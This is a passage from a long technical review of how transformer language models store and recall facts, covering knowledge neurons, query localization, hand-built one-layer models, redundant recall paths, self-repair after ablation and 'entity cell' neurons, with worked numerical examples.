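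However, not every correct answer clearly passed through English. At layer 21, the correct English word was not ranked first for about a quarter of the correct non-English answers. Word order could also matter. The English prompts mostly put the relation before the subject, as in "The official language in Canada is", while the Chinese and Japanese versions of this prompt begin with Canada. Only the English vector for "Canada" can therefore contain the request for a language.

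Two wordings of a question could also share attention heads but use different neurons. Lu and colleagues compared neurons directly, but between two tasks rather than two wordings. In one task, the model recalled a fact and expressed it in another language, and in the other it only translated the answer from English. Although the model had to produce the same word in both tasks, its neuron activation patterns in layers 22 to 27 had an average cosine similarity of only 0.5. To apply this to query localization, researchers would have to make the same comparison between paraphrases in one language and check whether the paraphrases still depend on the same heads.

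## What constructed models show about where selection can happen

In a trained language model, nobody knows in advance where a fact is stored or which part of the model selects it. Researchers have also studied one-layer transformers whose weights they set by hand, so that they know where every fact is. Different parts of these models can produce the same answers. Two wordings of a question can activate different neurons even when the model stores the fact only once and attention selects nothing.

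### Facts in attention or in the MLP

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) uses prompts with one subject and one relation among random filler words. The model has a single attention layer, with or without an MLP after it. The token vectors are random and fixed, so they can't store facts. No two relations share an answer; for example, no capital is also a currency.

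In the version without an MLP, the value and output matrices of the attention heads store the facts. They turn each word into the sum of all the answers it could lead to. "Ireland" becomes Dublin plus euro, and "capital" becomes Dublin plus Tokyo plus every other capital. Only Dublin is in both sums, so it gets the highest score. *Summing Up the Facts* found the same principle in Pythia.

In the other version, attention only copies the subject and relation to the last position, and the MLP maps their sum to the answer. One might expect a separate neuron for each fact, but the sketch of the proof gives every neuron a random key $w_i$ and the value

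$$v_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_x h(w_i \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x)}$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons, $x$ runs over all the stored facts, $e_x$ is the input for a fact, $u_{f(x)}$ is the vector of its answer and $h$ is a fixed polynomial. Every neuron contains a little of every answer. A fact can therefore be stored in the MLP without having knowledge neurons of its own.

Both versions need a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of facts, and Nichani and colleagues prove that no model could do much better. They also trained such models on random facts. With 1,024 facts (32 subjects and 32 relations), a model with fewer MLP parameters could still answer almost perfectly if it had more attention parameters, and vice versa. It always needed some attention to separate the subject and relation from the filler. This suggests that trained models can divide facts between attention and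 the MLP, but the experiment measured accuracy, not where a given model stored each fact.

### Facts in the subject's own vector

Adding up possible answers fails when relations share answers. Suppose Anna was born in Dublin and works in Cork. "Anna" adds a point to Dublin and a point to Cork, and "born in" adds a point to every city, so Dublin and Cork tie. The model needs a way to select one of them.

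Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, using $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. Each relation pairs every subject with a different item from one shared list, and the prompt consists of a subject and a relation. Unlike Nichani and colleagues, they let the token vectors vary and store the facts in them.

A subject's vector has one block for each relation, and each block contains a code for the answer. A code is a list of $6\log_2 N$ numbers, each 1 or −1, where $N$ is the number of subjects. This is long enough to keep all the codes clearly distinct. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, there are 65,536 facts. Each code has 72 numbers, and each subject's vector has 16 × 72 + 1 = 1,153, including one extra number for labelling relations. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96 numbers to each vector.

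What remains is to select the right block, which the paper does in two ways:

- **An MLP selects.** Attention gives the subject and relation equal weight whatever the question, and passes on their sum. If the question has relation $j$, the MLP subtracts a penalty of $2|j-\ell|$ from the neurons for block $\ell$. The penalty is zero for the right block and at least 2 for every other block, which is enough to silence it because the codes contain only 1 and −1.
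- **Attention heads select.** There is no MLP, but one head for each relation. If the question has that head's relation, the head attends to the subject and copies the matching block. Otherwise it attends to the relation word, where there is nothing to copy.

The sizes compare as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the first two rows:

| Construction | Where the facts are | What selects the answer | Size needed |
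|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues, no MLP | attention matrices | adding up possible answers | attention parameters in proportion to the number of facts |
| Nichani and colleagues, with MLP | MLP | MLP | MLP parameters in proportion to the number of facts |
| Ravfogel and colleagues, equal attention | subjects' vectors | MLP | vectors of $6R\log_2 N + 1$ numbers; MLP width proportional to $R\log N$ |
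| Ravfogel and colleagues, no MLP | subjects' vectors | $R$ heads | vectors of $6R\log_2 N + 6\log_2 R + 1$ numbers; heads of $6\log_2 N$ dimensions |

The MLP is small, but Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the total number of parameters is similar, because the facts have moved from the weights into the table of token vectors. In the example, that table has about 4.7 million numbers.

Selection can also be spread across several layers. In a third construction, each layer has two heads, and every layer after the first erases half of the remaining blocks, so selecting among 16 relations takes five layers.

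### Four facts in two models

A model with two subjects and two relations is small enough to work through by hand. Anna was born in Dublin and works in Cork, and Ben was born in Cork and works in Dublin. Each person's vector has one number for birthplace and a second for workplace, where 1 means Dublin and −1 means Cork. Anna is therefore (1, −1) and Ben is (−1, 1).

To keep the MLP to a single layer of neurons, give each relation its own switch instead of a numbered label. The switch $t_1$ is 1 if the question contains "born in" and 0 otherwise, and $t_2$ does the same for "works in". For each block $\ell$ there are two neurons:

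$$p_\ell = [a_\ell - 2(1-t_\ell)]_+ \qquad n_\ell = [-a_\ell - 2(1-t_\ell)]_+$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the number in the person's vector, and $[\;]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the sum of the $p$ neurons minus the sum of the $n$ neurons.

For "Anna, born in", $p_1$ is 1 − 0 = 1. The neuron $n_1$ gets −1 and stays at zero. Both workplace neurons have a penalty of 2, so they get −3 and −1 and also stay at zero. The output is 1, which means Dublin.

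The version with attention heads uses the same vectors for Anna and Ben. One head copies the first number if the question contains "born in", and the other copies the second number if the question contains "works in".

| Question | MLP version: active neuron | Head version: birth head copies | Head version: work head copies | Answer in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, born in | $p_1$ | 1 | 0 | Dublin |
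| Anna, works in | $n_2$ | 0 | −1 | Cork |
| Ben, born in | $n_1$ | −1 | 0 | Cork |
| Ben, works in | $p_2$ | 0 | 1 | Dublin |

In the MLP version, $p_1$ contains nothing about Anna, though it would look like a perfect knowledge neuron for her birthplace because it is the only active neuron and the answer disappears without it. It would be active for anyone born in Dublin, and if Anna's vector changed to (−1, −1), the model would output Cork without any change to the neurons' weights. The head version gives the same four answers without any MLP neurons.

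### Adding a second wording

Neither paper includes paraphrases, since each relation is a single token. The following extension of the MLP version is only an illustration. Let "native of" be a second way of asking for the birthplace, with its own switch $t_3$ and neurons $p_3$ and $n_3$. These neurons can get the answer from two places.

If the model stores the fact once, Anna's vector is still (1, −1), and the new neurons read the same first number as the old ones. If it stores the fact twice, her vector is (1, −1, 1), and the new neurons read the third number, a second copy of her birthplace. In both cases, "Anna, born in" activates only $p_1$ and "Anna, native of" activates only $p_3$, so the two wordings share no neurons and the consistency score of Chen and colleagues is zero.

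Other tests also fail to separate the cases:

| Test | Stored once | Stored twice |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons shared by the two wordings | none | none |
| Switch off $p_1$, ask "native of" | Dublin | Dublin |
| Weaken attention by a fifth, ask "born in" | $p_1$ falls from 1 to 0.4, $p_3$ stays at 0 | $p_1$ falls from 1 to 0.4, $p_3$ stays at 0 |
| Change Anna's first number to −1, ask "born in" | Cork | Cork |
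| Change Anna's first number to −1, ask "native of" | **Cork** | **Dublin** |

The second row matches Chen and colleagues' result from erasing one query's neurons, and the third matches the result of their suppression experiment. Attention in this model treats every question identically, so swapping attention patterns between the wordings would change nothing. Both results can therefore occur in a model where attention selects neither neurons nor copies.

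The test in the last row distinguishes the cases because it changes the stored information instead of the neurons that read it. If editing the information used for one wording also changes the answer to the other, both wordings depend on the same stored information. This test is much harder in a real model because someone first has to find the stored information. The edit must also be narrow, because changing the first and third numbers together would produce "Cork" for both wordings even if there were two copies. A ROME edit might similarly overwrite several copies at once.

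The same caution applies to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, which disables the components that support a fact in one task, tests the fact in another, and concludes that the two tasks rely on different parameters. If the disabled components only read the fact out, the model could store a single copy of the fact and still recall it in the other task.

The strongest form of query localization is also possible. In the head version, a third head could attend to Anna when the question contains "native of" and copy a third number. Attention would then choose between two stored copies. This would take more space, because each extra wording with its own copy needs another block in every subject's vector. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) makes a similar point about computations that occur in several programming languages. A network can make the same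 predictions whether it represents a computation once or separately for each language, but representing it once takes fewer dimensions. When space is limited, a model should therefore tend to store one copy, although large models may have room to spare.

### What training produced

A construction proves that some setting of the weights works, but training may find a different one. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, models with learned token vectors memorized every fact using 128 dimensions, far fewer than the 1,153 in the construction. Models with fixed random vectors needed at least 512.

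A simple linear formula could recover the answers from the learned vectors almost perfectly. The team then froze the MLP, invented new random facts, and used the formulas to calculate new vectors for the subjects. The frozen MLP correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. In models trained with fixed random vectors, the same procedure gave accuracy near chance. This is good evidence that the MLP in the models with learned vectors had learned to select answers rather than store them.

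However, the team had fixed attention to weight subject and relation equally, so only the MLP could do the selecting. The result therefore doesn't show that training tends to put selection in an MLP rather than in attention heads. The team reports similar results with learned attention, but without enough detail to tell whether the heads then did some of the selecting.

The errors of models that were too small also fit the theory. A model with 48 dimensions and 16 relations answered 59 percent of questions correctly. In 84 percent of its errors, it gave the right subject's answer for a different relation, like giving Anna's workplace when asked for her birthplace. This would happen by chance in 0.37 percent of errors. A model with fixed vectors and about the same accuracy did it in 39 percent of its errors.

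Other researchers deliberately placed the facts in the MLP. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) trained a transformer around an MLP containing known facts, then replaced that MLP with one containing different facts. If the answers match the new MLP's facts, the facts were stored in the MLP and not in the attention weights. The transformers used the MLP this way under several restrictions, including the removal of residual connections, so ordinary transformers may not behave the same way. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), swapping the MLP changed up to 10 percent of the facts with an editing score above 0.99. Facts moved with the MLP in these models and with the subjects' vectors in those of Ravfogel and colleagues, which confirms that the architecture and training setup can determine where facts are stored.

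### One copy or two after training

The closest trained counterpart to the second-wording example is in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025). The paper divided sentence templates into two "languages" that shared only names, places and years. Small six-layer models learned some facts in both languages and others in only one. The models then had to answer questions about the single-language facts in the other language.

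All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the set where they had learned them, but accuracy in the other set ranged from 40 to 100 percent. Models that transferred well had similar internal vectors for the same fact in both sets. The gradients were similar too, which suggests that the same parameters processed both versions. Similarity correlated with transfer at 0.97 for vectors and 0.94 for gradients. Poor transfer is harder to interpret, because a model might store a fact once and fail to retrieve it when the wording is unfamiliar.

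Models were more likely to store facts separately for each set of templates when a set was easy to recognize and helped predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. Making the answers equally common in both sets improved transfer, even when no fact appeared in both. Ordinary English paraphrases share many words, and their wording usually gives little information about the answer. If these results extend beyond the models tested, which had about two million parameters, a model should tend to store facts from such paraphrases together.

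Variety in the training text also matters. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) trained models on invented biographies. When each biography had only one wording, a probe could identify a person's employer in only 2 percent of cases until it reached the word right before the employer's name. When the biographies came in several wordings and orders, a probe could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them had appeared. This variety seems to have made the model attach the facts to the person's name, where different questions can use them.

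Storing one copy per wording is also a practical engineering choice. In *User as Engram* (2026), a memory system that stored each of four facts under one phrasing answered 50 percent of paraphrases correctly, mostly those that ended in the same words as the stored phrasing. Storing the facts under all five phrasings raised this to 100 percent but required five times as many copies. This shows that separate copies can support recall across phrasings, but the designers added those copies deliberately.

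For large pretrained models, the evidence so far is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to find answers in the vector at the subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best probes for facts about people ranked the right word first in the whole vocabulary 65 percent of the time. On a separate set of facts that the models could recall, probes on three models reached 53 to 55 percent, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer. The answers were easier to read in the middle and later layers than in the initial token vectors, which fits the three-step account of recall. But the team did not run its swap test on these models, so the probes don't show that the models use this information. Nichani and colleagues also leave open whether it is possible to tell if a particular fact in a larger model is stored in attention or in the MLP.

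## Whether one fact can be computed along several routes

In the constructed models, researchers chose how many copies of a fact to store. A model trained on ordinary text may compute the same answer in several ways, even when the wording of the question stays the same. This redundancy would complicate both claims, because paraphrases could seem to use different neurons even if storage doesn't depend on the wording, and the fact would have no single location.

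The most direct evidence comes from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026). They tested which layers have to process the subject's tokens before a model can answer correctly. They used Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it had answered correctly with a single token.

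### Finding the layers a fact needs

The main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The method uses two operations, both of which replace internal values only at the subject's tokens.

The first operation, locking, shows when the subject's representation is ready. The researchers copy a layer's output at "Angela Merkel" to every higher layer at the same position, so that those layers can't develop it further. If they lock too early, the model produces something like "The". In the example, layer 9 is the earliest at which locking still gives "German", so the search goes no further than layer 9.

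The second operation, isolating, tests whether some of the layers up to that point are enough. It needs a second prompt with a different answer, here "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". The two names have the same number of tokens and the same position in the sentence. For a chosen set of layers $\alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_k$, the input at the subject's position is

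$$I^{\ell} = \begin{cases} E_{\text{Merkel}} & \ell = \alpha_1 \\ O^{\alpha_{i-1}} & \ell = \alpha_i,\ i > 1 \\ I^{\ell}_{\text{Gates}} & \text{for skipped layers below } \alpha_k \end{cases}$$

where $E$ is the subject's initial vectors and $O$ a layer's output. Merkel's vectors therefore pass only through the chosen layers, and the skipped layers process Gates. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel.

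At each step, the greedy search jumps as far ahead as it can while the model still answers correctly. In the example, a jump from the initial vectors to layer 5 produces the wrong answer, "English", but a jump to layer 4 works. From layer 4, the furthest successful jump is to layer 8. A candidate must pass two tests, one with the later layers running normally and one with the subject locked at layer 9. The search stops when locking the latest chosen layer is enough for the right answer. It may not find the shortest path, because a smaller first jump might have allowed larger ones later.

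### How many layers the paths use

Hochman and colleagues call the result of this search the primary path. They then reran the search without the upper limit (layer 9 in the example), so it could find an alternative path ending anywhere in the model.

| Average per path | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer needed | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
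| Length, counting the initial vectors | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Computing a fact therefore usually takes several layers. In most cases the subject's representation was ready early in the model, but for some facts it was ready only at layer 15 or even 20.

The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title fits Qwen better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6 percent of primary paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1 percent in Llama. If the layers are numbered from 0, the averages imply that a primary path in Llama uses about 4.9 of the 5.6 layers up to its end point.

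A layer can be necessary without storing any part of the fact. Hochman and colleagues note that it might instead prepare the subject's vector for a later lookup, or convert the result into a form the model can use. It might also correct errors from the layer before it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers in Llama 3.1 8B partly undo each other's contributions in ordinary runs, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Skipping one layer of such a pair could leave an error uncorrected, while skipping both might do little harm.

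The subject's vector at the end of the path was necessary but often not sufficient. When Hochman and colleagues replaced it with Gates's from that point on, the model lost the right answer in more than 99 percent of cases. When they kept only this final vector and used Gates's at every earlier layer, Llama still failed in 44.5 percent of cases and Qwen in 56.05 percent. For these facts, later words in the prompt evidently also use the subject's vector from earlier layers. About half of Llama's primary paths contained at least one layer that had to pass information about the subject to later words.

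### What the alternative paths show

The search found an alternative path that differed from the primary one for 80.1 percent of facts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. A path counts as different if even one layer differs, but judging by the averages in the table, most pairs probably differ in more than one. The researchers also joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one. For 35.4 percent of prompts in Llama and 32.8 percent in Qwen, at least one such hybrid worked, so different layers can sometimes do the same job.

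Hochman and colleagues describe the alternative paths as deeper and longer than the ones the model uses in normal runs. Some of the extra depth probably comes from the search, which always takes the largest jump and no longer has an upper limit. Depth also depends on the replacement values. When the researchers gave skipped layers Merkel's most recent vector instead of Gates's, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average rather than 13.93, but their average length hardly changed (8.99 instead of 9.47). The number of steps is therefore a more reliable finding than the layers where they occur.

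The alternative paths appeared only under intervention. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model uses the deeper layers this way in an ordinary run, or whether this ability is a remnant of training. The alternative paths also don't show that the model stores "German" twice, because two paths could share the layer that supplies the answer and differ in the steps around it.

The method can't settle whether a fact has fixed neurons, because it treats each layer as a single unit. An average primary path in Llama contains about 70,000 MLP neurons, which could include four that respond to every wording. Results can depend heavily on the choice of unit, as Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Across six tasks and five models, the important attention heads and feed-forward layers were very consistent within a task, but also largely the same for other tasks.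 The important neurons were more specific to a task but far less consistent within it.

Hochman and colleagues compared prompts that put the relation first with prompts that put the subject first, but they did not compare paraphrases. When the subject came first, paths ended in later layers in Llama but not in Qwen. There was no other clear trend. The sample was small, and the two groups contained different facts. Asking for the same facts in both orders would be a better test.

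### Self-repair after removing a component

Earlier evidence of redundancy came from removing parts of a model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's top answer, and how much that score fell when they replaced the output with one from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt later ones.

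Later layers made up for part of the loss. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after the researchers removed attention layer 18. The recovery of about 70 percent that Heimersheim and Nanda cite occurred in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest.

That figure combines two kinds of response, and only one resembles a backup. In the other, late feed-forward layers, which often reduce the score of the leading answer, reduce it less because the score is already lower. Suppose an attention layer adds 5 points to "Dublin" and a later feed-forward layer subtracts 3. Without the attention layer, the feed-forward layer has nothing to reduce, so "Dublin" loses 2 points rather than 5. This counts as restoring 60 percent of the loss, although nothing else supplied "Dublin". When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from this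 weaker reduction.

Some of the recovery requires no response from any layer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from several models while the models processed ordinary text. The recovery was partial and varied greatly between prompts. Perhaps 30 percent of it came from normalization, a step that rescales the final vector to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink the vector, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. If "Dublin" has a score of 15 and the head supplied 0.5 of it, enlarging the remainder by 2 percent gives 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

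Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes from components that were already working against the removed signal. They asked four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct, whether factual statements were true. Instead of simply switching off the neurons that contributed most to the verdict, they changed the signal in steps. A component's contribution $E_r$ followed a straight line:

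$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. A negative $\gamma_r$ marks a counterweight, which opposes the signal in normal runs and does so less as the signal weakens. By contrast, an emergency backup would contribute nothing until the signal fell below some level. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The proportions may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The task was also to judge statements, which differs from recalling facts.

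*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) argues that some backups really are dormant. Its method removes a set of main components, then measures how much more important each remaining component becomes. On a task in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right person's name, this method found the backup attention heads known from earlier work. Ahmad and colleagues interpret the same task differently. Of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small, seven followed their law, and all seven were counterweights.

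Either explanation supports the earlier warning that the attribution score can underrate a neuron when other components make up for its loss.

### Degenerate knowledge neurons

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, an earlier paper by the team behind query localization, looked for redundancy among individual neurons. It introduced the term "degenerate knowledge neurons" for sets of neurons that can each express the same fact. Suppose a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Removing neurons 1 and 2 hardly changes the answer's probability, and neither does removing neurons 3, 4 and 5, but removing all five lowers it a lot. The term comes from biology, where degenerate parts overlap in function without being identical. Each set may also serve other facts, so the model could not simply do without it.

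The formal test uses two thresholds. Let $P(N)$ be the answer's probability when all the fact's knowledge neurons $N$ are active. A set $D$ of those neurons is degenerate if

$$P(N) - P(N \setminus S) \le T_{\text{low}} \ \text{ for every proper subset } S \subsetneq D, \qquad P(N) - P(N \setminus D) > T_{\text{high}}$$

Checking every subset quickly becomes impractical. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets but only 190 pairs, so the researchers tested only pairs.

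In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) extended the search to neuron groups of any size. They grouped neurons by the strength of the connections between them and kept the groups that gave the answer a high probability when active. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by 9.32 percent on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60 percent. For the original pairs, suppressing one neuron raised the probability by 0.8 percent, and suppressing both lowered it by only 0.9 percent.

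Ordinary addition can produce the contrast between 9 and 56 percent even if neither group holds the whole fact. If a model chooses between two answers, the one that leads by $m$ points has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose two groups each add 2 points to the lead of "Dublin", which has no other support. The probability is 0.98 with both groups, 0.88 with one and 0.50 with neither, so removing one group lowers it by 10 percent and removing both lowers it by 49 percent. The two groups could each add their 2 points without storing the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital, if one promoted capitals in general and the other promoted words connected with Ireland, as in the additive account of recall in *Summing Up the Facts*.

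### Different circuits for the same computation

Redundancy could also affect which components a search finds. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* using a simple copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model has to predict D. They kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits' connections differed with token frequency, which might suggest that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

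However, connections found only for one frequency band also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the core connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search algorithm chooses among redundant connections, and that small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps. As a check, they trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. But copying a token from the prompt doesn't require stored facts, so low overlap between paraphrases could still have a cause other than redundancy.

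Other studies suggest that some differences are real. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for different variants of the same task and tested each circuit on the other variants. The circuits transferred in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

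*Query Circuits* (2025), which also uses the name-completion task, offers a middle position. It searched for circuits of 500 connections using several paraphrases of one query. The circuits differed, but all of them included the same 66 connections. The paper takes this as evidence of a shared core that is largely hidden by the differences between the full circuits.

### How redundancy could produce low overlap

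Redundancy could explain the low consistency scores. For example, suppose neurons A and B both promote "Dublin" however the question is worded, but the wording affects how strongly each does so. Together they give "Dublin" a lead of 5 points over its only rival, which gives it a probability of 0.99.

| Wording | A adds | B adds | Probability without A | Probability without B | A's score | B's score |
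|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Second | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Dai and colleagues set the cut-off for a knowledge neuron at a fifth of the highest score, so only A counts for the first wording and only B for the second. The consistency score is therefore zero, although both neurons are active for both wordings and either alone could produce "Dublin". Erasing A affects the second wording less than the first, and "Dublin" remains the top answer for both. This resembles the erasure results for inconsistent facts, where most answers survived even on the edited query.

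If a model stores a fact redundantly in two places, no single neuron is essential, so the fact doesn't have one location. A weaker version of the fixed-location claim would still hold, since those two places would stay the same for every wording. The query-localization claim requires selection among several sources, and redundancy provides only the sources. Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths without changing the wording, so the existence of several routes isn't evidence that the wording determines which one the model uses.

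Researchers could distinguish these possibilities with a variant of the earlier test for separate copies, disabling the first wording's neurons and observing the second wording's neurons without activating them. If the second set already contributes before the first is disabled, the wordings share redundant neurons, as in the example. If the second set becomes active only afterwards, it is a backup. If it stays inactive and the answer disappears, even though that set can supply the answer when the second wording is used, the result would support query localization.

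## Neurons that stay the same across wordings

The best evidence for fixed neurons concerns entities rather than facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Itay Yona and colleagues describe single MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or film regardless of which property the prompt mentions. Suppressing such a neuron can stop a model from recalling facts about that entity, and activating it can restore the recall. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

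### Finding an entity's cell

Yona and colleagues took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, and looked for each entity's cell in seven models. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Some neurons are very active on almost any text, so the researchers first measured each neuron's average and standard deviation on 399 general prompts. They then expressed its activation as $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below that average. The stability score of neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

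$$S_{\ell j} = \frac{(\text{mean of } z_{\ell j})^2}{(\text{standard deviation of } z_{\ell j}) + \epsilon}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the prompts about the entity, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate cell.

The score favors neurons that respond strongly and evenly, but the researchers used only two prompts per entity, and two values can be close by chance. Suppose one neuron has $z$ values of 30 and 36. Its mean is 33 and its standard deviation is 3, so it scores 363. A neuron with values of 10.0 and 10.2 responds only about a third as strongly but scores about 1,020. Qwen2.5-7B has roughly 530,000 MLP neurons, so some are likely to have two close values by chance.

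However, chance probably doesn't decide most of the rankings. The instruction-tuned version of the same model has slightly different weights, which should reshuffle accidental ties, yet its top-ranked cell was the same for 190 of the 200 entities. This comparison doesn't show whether two other prompts would have led to the same neurons.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the clearest results, 99 percent of the top cells were in layers 0 to 5 of 28. The score itself may partly explain this. In the first layers, attention has carried little information from "origin" or "role" to the name's last token, so activations there vary little between prompts, and low variation raises the score. But the score can't be the whole explanation, because it also picked deeper and more scattered neurons in the four models from outside the Qwen family.

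### Suppressing and activating a cell

To suppress a cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They measured recall by the log-probability of correct answers, using unfamiliar names as a baseline. For Barack Obama's cell, neuron 10941 in layer 2, a factor of −3 reduced recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, suppression substantially impaired recall about the cell's own entity without disrupting the model generally.

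The researchers conclude that these neurons are necessary for recall, but multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 does more than remove its contribution. A neuron that normally adds one unit of its value vector to the residual stream now subtracts three, and this change of four units could override other neurons that identify Obama equally well. Setting the activation to zero would be a fairer test of whether the model needs the neuron.

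The activation experiment is more impressive. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to the average for many entities. They then changed only the cell's activation, to

$$m + \alpha(v - m)$$

where $m$ is the neuron's average over entities and $v$ its activation for the missing entity. With $\alpha = 1$, the neuron is as active as if the name were there.

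The test used two questions about each of the 131 entities. With the name present, the model had a correct answer among its top five predictions for 109 of the 262 questions. On those 109, activating the entity's own cell at X put a correct answer in the top five 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for another entity's cell and 1.8 percent for the average vector alone. Using up to five neurons instead of one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42, out of 79.

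However, Yona and colleagues tried nine values of $\alpha$ between 1 and 200 for each entity and kept the one that worked best. If $m$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 8.5, setting $\alpha$ to 16 raises the activation to 128.5, far above anything the name itself produces. Trying nine strengths also gives the right cell nine chances to succeed, which could inflate the 63.3 percent somewhat but is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points. The high settings matter more for the interpretation, because an effect that appears only at 16 times the normal strength is weak evidence of what the neuron does in an ordinary run.

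The researchers found the cells with short phrases and tested them on full questions, so the cells evidently don't depend on one form of prompt. They also don't store a particular fact in the sense of Dai and colleagues. A neuron writes the same value vector whatever the question, so if activating it produces a spouse after one question and a birthplace after another, later parts of the model must use the question to reach the answer. Yona and colleagues therefore describe the cells as access points to knowledge distributed elsewhere.

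### The entity or the last word of its name

Yona and colleagues also varied how names were written. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. They infer that these neurons represent the entity rather than a string of letters.

Their list of all 200 cells makes this less certain. It contains four pairs of names that end in the same word, and in three of them both names have the same cell:

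| Names | Cell (layer, neuron) | Passed the suppression test |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid / Atlético de Madrid | both 2, 10473 | both |
| Japan / Empire of Japan | both 1, 7726 | both |
| Troy / Helen of Troy | both 2, 17460 | only Troy |
| Mexico / New Mexico | 1, 977 / 4, 10866 | only New Mexico |

A shared cell could be reasonable for Japan and the Empire of Japan, which are closely related, but less so for Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, a football club, or for Troy and Helen of Troy, a person. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each name. In early layers, that token has received little information from the words before it, so some cells may respond to "Madrid" or "Troy" regardless of the full name.

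Detecting only the final word of a name wouldn't explain why the same neuron responds to both "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation", or to Paris in different scripts. Mexico and New Mexico also have different neurons, so earlier words in a name can matter. Perhaps the neurons respond to a familiar concept in any spelling, but sometimes also respond to a shorter name inside a longer one. The neuron for Troy would then be active for Helen of Troy too, while other neurons identify Helen. Consistent with this, suppressing the shared neuron impaired recall about Troy but not about Helen.

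The evidence on altered names is thin, because the main examples are one person, one organization and one city. Variants that keep the surname "Obama" also can't show whether a cell identifies Barack Obama or the surname. Michelle Obama would be a better control than Donald Trump, because if suppressing the cell also impaired recall about her, the cell would be responding to the surname or the family.

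It matters less to the dispute over paraphrases which of these the neurons identify, because rewording a question usually leaves the subject's name unchanged. A neuron that responds to "Troy" would be active in every wording that mentions Troy.

### Weaker results in other models

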